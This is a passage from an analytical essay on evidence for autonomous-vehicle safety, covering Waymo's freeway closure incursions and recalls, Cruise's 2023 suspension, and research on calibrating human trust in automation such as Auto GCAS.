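According to Potter, Waymo can return to the freeways once it proves that its driverless cars reliably notice and respond properly to roadworks, emergency vehicles and similar dangers. The DMV has set no timetable. Waymo told Potter that it was working with the state to resume freeway operations, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also stressed that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing.

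The lack of injuries is weak evidence of how dangerous the incursions are. Eleven incursions without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one in four would end in a collision. A road worker would find even a much smaller risk unacceptable.

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One covers manual traffic control, because the cars failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled them to. Waymo had fixed this before it filed. The other covers closed freeway lanes, which a car may enter and keep driving in under unusual circumstances, according to a Waymo statement quoted in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Rivers reported on November 30 that each recall appeared to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles and that the company was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem.

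At the start of December 2026, Waymo's cars are still carrying passengers on city streets, but the company is testing on freeways only with trained specialists behind the wheel.

### Why a quiet summer proved little

Waymo had good reasons to think the June repair would work. It had identified causes, changed the software to address them, and added a second safeguard for cars that entered a construction zone anyway. If there were no incursions between the return in June and October 1, the service may also have seemed to have recovered.

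But going that long without an incursion is weak evidence that the repair worked. Waymo's filing lists incursions on three dates in the first six months of public freeway service, or about one date every two months. (Counting dates is better than counting cars, because seven cars that fail on the same night probably share a cause.) By the usual rule, Waymo would need three times that interval, or six months, without an incursion to show with 95% confidence that the new rate was no higher than the old one. Even if the repair had done nothing, Waymo had about a one in five chance of getting from June 25 to October 1 without an incursion. The real chance was higher, because Waymo brought the service back gradually and the cars drove fewer freeway miles at first.

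To find out whether the new software handled construction zones in general, Waymo needed to test it on closures that its engineers had not used while developing the repair, with missing signs, knocked-over cones and lanes that shift halfway along. Replaying the seven Bay Area incursions would show only whether the software handled those seven. The Phoenix cars had missed signs at ramps, while the Bay Area cars drove between cones, so measures based on the Phoenix cases did not prevent the Bay Area incursions.

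Some of those tests should have included a second hazard, because in May the software may have weighed the closure against other dangers and made the wrong choice. A test on an empty road can't reveal that kind of mistake. The tester should arrange for a truck to merge towards the car just as the cones begin, and vary how close the truck comes.

Another useful test would have been to withhold the advance list of planned closures. Suppose the list correctly covers 95% of closures and the car always avoids those, but it enters one in 100 of the rest. Overall, it enters one closure in 2,000. But when a road crew works somewhere that isn't on the list, the chance that the car enters that closure is one in 100. If the company never tests the car without the list, it can't tell how much of the car's success comes from its own perception.

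The company could also have looked for warning signs short of an incursion. If a car recognises a closure with 200 metres to spare in July but only 60 in September, something has got worse, even though the car hasn't failed yet. The company should record how far each car was from the closure when it changed its plan, and every time a remote worker had to correct a car.

A limit set in advance would have helped in October. Waymo could have promised, for example, to stop driverless freeway service after the second incursion. The state would then not have had to decide, after eleven incursions, how many were too many. The limit has to be in place before the service returns, because otherwise each new incident can look isolated.

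### What would justify another return

The DMV's condition sets no numerical threshold, so somebody has to decide what counts as reliable. A reasonable first step is for Waymo to explain all 24 incursions in its recalls and show that the new software avoids them, even when testers change the layout, lighting and traffic. This step is necessary, but Waymo may have done much of it in June.

The next test uses closures the company hasn't seen. As with miles, showing with 95% confidence that the cars enter no more than one closure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 closures without the cars entering any. The closures must all be different, because 100 cars passing the same row of cones provide little more evidence than one car. If the specialists now testing on freeways could visit 50 new closures a night, this would take 60 nights.

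The specialists will intervene before a car reaches the workers, so Waymo would have to reconstruct each takeover and count it as a failure if the car would have entered the closed lane without the intervention. On a closed track, testers can let the mistake continue because dummies stand in for the workers.

Even entering one closure in 1,000 may be too often. If the fleet met 200 different closures a night, cars would enter one about every five nights. Demonstrating a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 closures, which may not be practical on real roads.

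A second barrier could make up part of the difference. Suppose a car that has entered a construction zone detects the error, slows down and leaves safely at least nine times in ten. If the first barrier fails once in 1,000 closures, a dangerous incursion would happen at most once in 10,000 closures. Testers could support the nine-in-ten figure by staging about 30 incursions, provided all of them end safely.

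This multiplication is valid only if the two barriers fail independently, which is doubtful if both rely on the same perception software. The November recall describes cars that entered a closed lane and kept driving, which suggests that both barriers sometimes failed together. The staged incursions should therefore use layouts in which the first barrier has already failed.

Traffic breaks need their own tests, preferably with Highway Patrol officers driving as they normally do. Even if a car handles 3,000 sets of cones, that doesn't show whether it will stay behind a police vehicle weaving across four lanes.

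If the results are good, the state could let the cars return in stages. It might start with a few dozen cars on a few stretches of freeway, and allow each stage to cover no more closures than all the earlier stages combined. The early stages should include night driving. If crews close most lanes at night, a company could build up a clean record much faster by day, but that record would provide little evidence about the conditions in which the cars are likely to fail.

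The state should also ask how Waymo will handle later updates. The company could rerun the closure tests on each release before it drives on freeways without a specialist. This would take fewer than 60 nights if the company has a good simulator and checks a sample of the simulated results on the road. But if a release substantially changes perception or planning, the assessor's confidence that it is no worse than the previous version may fall well below 99%, and she would be right to ask for more evidence.

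### Cruise and the cost of an incomplete account

California's restriction on Waymo is narrow. Three years earlier, the department that imposed it stopped a competitor's entire driverless service in the state, partly because it could no longer rely on the company's statements.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained in a recall that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, which it was designed to handle by pulling out of traffic. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor collision, but here the car needed to stay where it was.

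On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its grounds included that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said that the video Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended when the car first stopped, and that officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video.

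The law firm Quinn Emanuel published its investigation for Cruise in January 2024. It found that staff had intended to inform regulators by playing the whole video and had not described the dragging aloud, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. The investigators found no proof that staff meant to deceive anyone, but they criticised the company's leadership and its hostile attitude to regulators. Later in 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out the dragging.

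Cruise never restored its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. A California State Assembly document still lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both permits.

The pedestrian's injuries alone might have led to a suspension, since the car had behaved dangerously. But the company's incomplete account also limited the department's options. To restrict only the conditions in which a company's cars failed and let the rest of the service continue, officials have to trust the company's reports. Otherwise they can't be sure where else the cars have failed.

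Leaving out incidents also weakens the statistics. If a company reports a random half of its serious events, 275 million miles with no reported serious events provide about as much evidence as half that many miles with full reporting. In practice, a company is more likely to leave out the events that look worst, and the assessor can't correct for that.

Waymo says it restricted its own freeway driving in May and "proactively notified state and federal regulators", according to Quartz (2026). Its recall filings list the dates, number of cars and suspected causes. The cars still entered closed lanes again in October, but these disclosures let the DMV compare the new incursions with the earlier ones and see that the repair had failed. This would have been much harder if the company had described each incident only after someone found a video of it.

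Regulators can also rely less on a company's honesty. California's updated rules set stricter readiness criteria for permits and require broader data reporting, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. After a serious crash, a regulator should directly receive the complete recording and sensor log, from before the impact until someone moves the car. If officials had received such a file from Cruise, they could have discovered the dragging themselves, whatever happened in the meeting.

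## Matching people's trust to the evidence

A passenger or pedestrian has much less evidence than a regulator, perhaps a few rides and a news story. Her trust is calibrated if it matches what the car can do.

### What trust rests on

A lot of later work builds on Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004). They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that doesn't always follow from it. For example, a busy operator may trust a system but leave it off because switching it on takes too much effort.

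Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), defined misuse as relying on a machine too much and disuse as relying on it too little. Misuse can lead people to stop monitoring the machine properly. Disuse often happens because a system gives too many false alarms. Lee and See describe a case of each. A faulty navigation system let the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drift off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening, and the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

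Trust can also be too general. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean how closely trust follows the abilities of a particular function at a particular time. In December 2026, a person with specific trust might take a Waymo across town but doubt that it could handle freeway roadworks. Someone who has heard only that the cars have 82% fewer injury crashes may wrongly assume that the figure covers freeways.

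According to Lee and See, trust in automation depends on performance, process and purpose. For a driverless car, performance is mainly its record, process is how it detects a row of cones and decides what to do, and purpose is what its designers built it for. Trust based on only one of these can be fragile. For instance, a passenger who knows only the crash figures has little to help her interpret news that California has barred the cars from freeways.

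People who are inclined to trust automation can still monitor it carefully. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation noticed 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others noticed 18.7%. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

Calibration is hard to measure. *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) describes calibrated trust as corresponding exactly to a system's capabilities and performance. But experimenters usually ask people to rate their trust on a scale such as 1 to 7, and nobody knows what crash rate a 5 should correspond to. This makes it easier to test whether trust moves in the right direction than whether it is at the right level. It might be better to ask people how many of 1,000 closed lanes they think an automated car would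 enter, and compare their answers with test results.

### How trust falls and recovers

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a driving simulator with a Level 3 system. Each person made three drives of about 15 minutes along the same 33 km of highway and could watch YouTube. Eight times per drive, the researchers asked them to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7.

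The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves towards the lane marking, and the participants believed that half their pay depended on how well it went, though everyone was paid in full. They said they trusted the system less on the second drive, and they also watched the road more and took over more often. The design can't show whether the rain, the swerves or the money mattered most.

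On the third drive, the car failed twice, each time swerving into the next lane for about 20 seconds, or some 700 metres at 130 km/h. Trust fell at once and then recovered fully over time. People watched the road less as soon as the swerving stopped, though the researchers had expected them to keep watching closely for a while after a failure. Questions about trust alone would not have shown how quickly people looked away.

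That recovery in trust may have gone further than the evidence justified. The people whose car failed early drove for about 11 more minutes after the second swerve. If the car had kept failing at an average of twice every 15 minutes, it would still have had a 23% chance of getting through those 11 minutes without another failure. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers would benefit from help recalibrating their trust after a failure.

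Ebinger and colleagues also compared early failures with late ones, because previous studies disagreed about which reduced trust more. One study had asked about trust only at the end, when a late failure was still fresh in people's minds. Another had added up ratings from the whole session, so a late failure affected fewer of them. Ebinger's team used repeated ratings and found that the timing made no difference. However, their sample was small, and the participants were in a simulator, where they faced no physical danger.

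### Drivers who stop watching

With Level 2 driver assistance, the driver's attention is the only safeguard, and too much trust in the system can remove it. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), people drove repeatedly with a reliable Level 2 system, and their trust rose a little in the early sessions and then levelled off.

The system failed at the end of the last drive. Of 22 people, 19 intervened only after they had passed a speed limit sign and were going too fast. Eight of these 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two people hit an obstacle. Two out of 22 is 9%, but with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 29%. The small rise in trust was a poor guide to how late most people would react.

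The NTSB investigated a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018. A Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, steered out of its lane towards the barrier where a ramp splits from the freeway, sped up to about 71 mph and hit the barrier. The driver, who had a game running on his phone, did not brake or steer, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash.

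A car at 60 mph travels about 160 metres in six seconds, so a driver who was watching would probably have had time to steer back. The NTSB concluded that Autopilot's limitations, the driver's distraction and his overreliance on the system caused the crash, and that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement contributed to it.

The driver knew about the problem and had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips. Warning people about a limitation may therefore not be enough if their job is to watch a machine that nearly always works. Parasuraman and Riley call the designer's share of such failures "abuse", meaning automating a task without due regard for how well people can do the part left to them.

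### Whose trust matters when nobody drives

In a driverless taxi, a passenger who falls asleep makes the car no more dangerous. Her main decision is whether to get in.

Excessive trust becomes a bigger problem for people outside the car. Suppose a pedestrian has heard that Waymo's cars have 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and steps out 10 metres in front of one going 25 mph. With a half-second response and hard braking, the car still hits her at about 18 mph. The 93% figure reflects roughly how people behave around the cars now, and it may not hold if they become bolder.

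Remote staff can also trust the car too much. A worker who confirms at one dark signal after another that it is safe to cross, and never finds a problem, may start approving requests without looking properly. The company could check for this by occasionally inserting a recorded request that the worker should refuse.

### What a passenger learns from riding

In early 2025, the American Automobile Association found that 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, up from 9% a year before. It also found that 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. These answers are again about a hypothetical trip.

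People who have ridden in the cars chose to, so they probably trusted the cars more to begin with. Comparing them with people who haven't ridden therefore wouldn't show what riding does to trust. To find that out, researchers would need to question the same people before and after a first ride, and preferably offer the ride to a random half of them.

Even if riding increases trust, it provides almost no evidence about serious crashes. The table assumes 100 trips of five miles each and uses Waymo's published injury-crash rates for its own cars and for average human drivers. The last row is invented.

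| Driver | Injury crashes per million miles | Chance that 100 trips pass without one |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.67 | 99.97% |
| Average human | 3.77 | 99.8% |
| Ten times worse than the average human | 37.7 | 98% |

A regular passenger would almost certainly have no crashes with any of the three, so she has to look to the fleet's record for evidence about these rare events. She can learn from her own trips about things that happen often, such as hard braking or awkward places to get out. If one trip in 20 includes a strange stop, she will see about five in 100 trips.

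### A system that waits until the last moment

Fighter pilots provide an unusually good record of how trust in a real safety system develops. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on its F-16s in 2014. The system is meant to prevent accidents in which pilots fly working aircraft into the ground, often because they are disoriented or have passed out under high acceleration. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

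The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it or turn it off, so it protects only pilots who trust it enough to leave it on.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, which is understandable given that earlier warning systems had suffered from false alarms. Warnings are also no use to an unconscious pilot.

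To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, the developers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The result was a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop regarding a recovery as premature and the last moment it can still clear the ground.

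Earlier efforts had used height above the ground to trigger a recovery, which works poorly because aircraft descend at different rates. A jet descending at 200 metres a second covers 300 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 20 metres a second takes 15. A recovery triggered at that height could come too late for the first jet and be a nuisance to the pilot of the second.

Air Combat Command reports that, before the system entered service, its developers tested it in 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. By the usual statistical rule, this gives 95% confidence that the system would fail in no more than about one in 560 recoveries of the kinds tested.

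Pilots were still sceptical of a system that takes full control of their aircraft, and initially "did not really like" it, as Lyons explained in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots carried out between 2015 and 2018.

| Year of the study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust |
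|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| Second | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| Third | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off. Technical explanations of the errors helped. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) found that pilots attributed faults to hardware problems and kept a healthy scepticism, and concluded that the pilots' trust was generally appropriate.

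The turning point came in the second year, when pilots saw a video of the system saving a student. Lockheed Martin describes such a recording from the Arizona Air National Guard, in which a student passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and the aircraft headed for the ground. The system began to pull the aircraft up, and the student woke and helped complete the recovery. Pilots also became familiar with the manoeuvre by practising a similar recovery that they could trigger themselves.

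Lyons gives performance as the main driver of trust in the second year, but the causes are hard to separate. Engineers used the findings to improve the system, so pilots in the third year were judging a better product, and a fix for the remaining nuisance activations was on its way. The number of participants also fell each year. If sceptics were more likely to drop out, the increase in trust looks larger than it was.

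The recorded saves suggest that high trust was reasonable. The system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. NEWSru.co.il's *Israeli F-16s to Be Fitted with American Ground-Collision Avoidance System* (2026, in Russian) reports a more recent count of at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* (2026) adds three F-22s.

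Pilots can also trust the system too much. It was meant to prevent up to 98% of the accidents in the historical record, so a pilot who believes it will always save him is wrong. Lyons, Ho and colleagues warned that such a pilot might fly more aggressively. They had the same concern about the display, which shows two arrowheads that come together as the aircraft nears the point of recovery. The arrowheads help pilots anticipate the system, but a pilot could also use them to fly closer to the ground.

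### Why the street is different

A fighter pilot usually flies the aircraft, and Auto GCAS takes over only when it is about to hit the ground. The system can wait that long because the pilot normally prevents collisions. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so it must start slowing much earlier. It must also deal with cyclists who may turn without warning, whereas Auto GCAS avoids mapped terrain that doesn't move.

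Prevented crashes are also easier to recognise in aircraft than in cars. If an aircraft is diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot, anyone watching the recording can see that it would have crashed without intervention. When a robotaxi slows for a side street and nobody pulls out, the recording doesn't show whether the car prevented anything. A company can publish videos of dramatic escapes, but it chooses which ones to show, and viewers don't learn how often the car failed in similar situations.

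Pilots also receive training and technical explanations, and they can discuss activations with colleagues who fly the same aircraft. Robotaxi passengers get little of this, and pedestrians get none.

### Comfort and judgement

Companies often try to build trust by showing passengers what an automated car has detected. *Information vs situation* (2025) describes a virtual-reality study in which a display of the car's complete surroundings took more mental effort but made the ride less stressful. People who had used this more informative display were also more willing to try a real automated vehicle.

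That is evidence about comfort. To find out whether a display improves judgement, researchers have to test it in a car that makes mistakes as well as in a reliable one. The table shows invented ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Display | Trust in the reliable car | Trust in the faulty car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Reassuring | 6 | 6 |
| Informative | 6 | 3 |

Both displays would score the same in an experiment that used only the reliable car. The reassuring display makes passengers happier, but it also makes them more confident in a car they should doubt.

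A screen that draws every detected object could help a passenger notice that the car has missed a pedestrian, if she compares the screen with the street. It would help less when the car detects something but responds badly. In April's flood, the car had detected the water, so showing it on the screen might have wrongly reassured a passenger.

Bryan Reimer of MIT wants companies to be more open about what their cars can't do and how much they depend on people. "It is not autonomous driving," he told Sataua. He calls it highly automated, with many "human components behind the scenes", including the remote staff. He thinks admitting this would earn companies more trust and help passengers judge how much to trust the cars, because people accept technology more readily when they understand its limitations.

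These two benefits can conflict. If people trust the cars too much on some kind of road, an honest account should make them trust the cars less there, even if the company loses rides. The pilots' experience partly supports Reimer, since their trust grew as they learned more about Auto GCAS. But evidence that the system worked was also growing. The driver in Mountain View also shows that someone can know about a limitation and still not act on it. Candour probably works better for a passenger, who makes one decision before the ride, than for a driver, who has to stay alert throughout.

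A useful notice would give specifics, for example that the cars don't currently take passengers on freeways, that they may stop or suspend service in a flood, and that remote staff can advise a car but can't steer it. A week later, the company could ask riders what the car would do in each case. If they feel safer but give the wrong answers, the notice has reassured them without improving their understanding of the car.

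Most pedestrians will never see the notice, so they have to judge the car by how it moves. If it starts slowing well before a crossing, a pedestrian can see before she steps off the kerb that it is giving way. If it brakes late and hard, it may still stop in time, but she has to decide whether to cross before she knows that it will.
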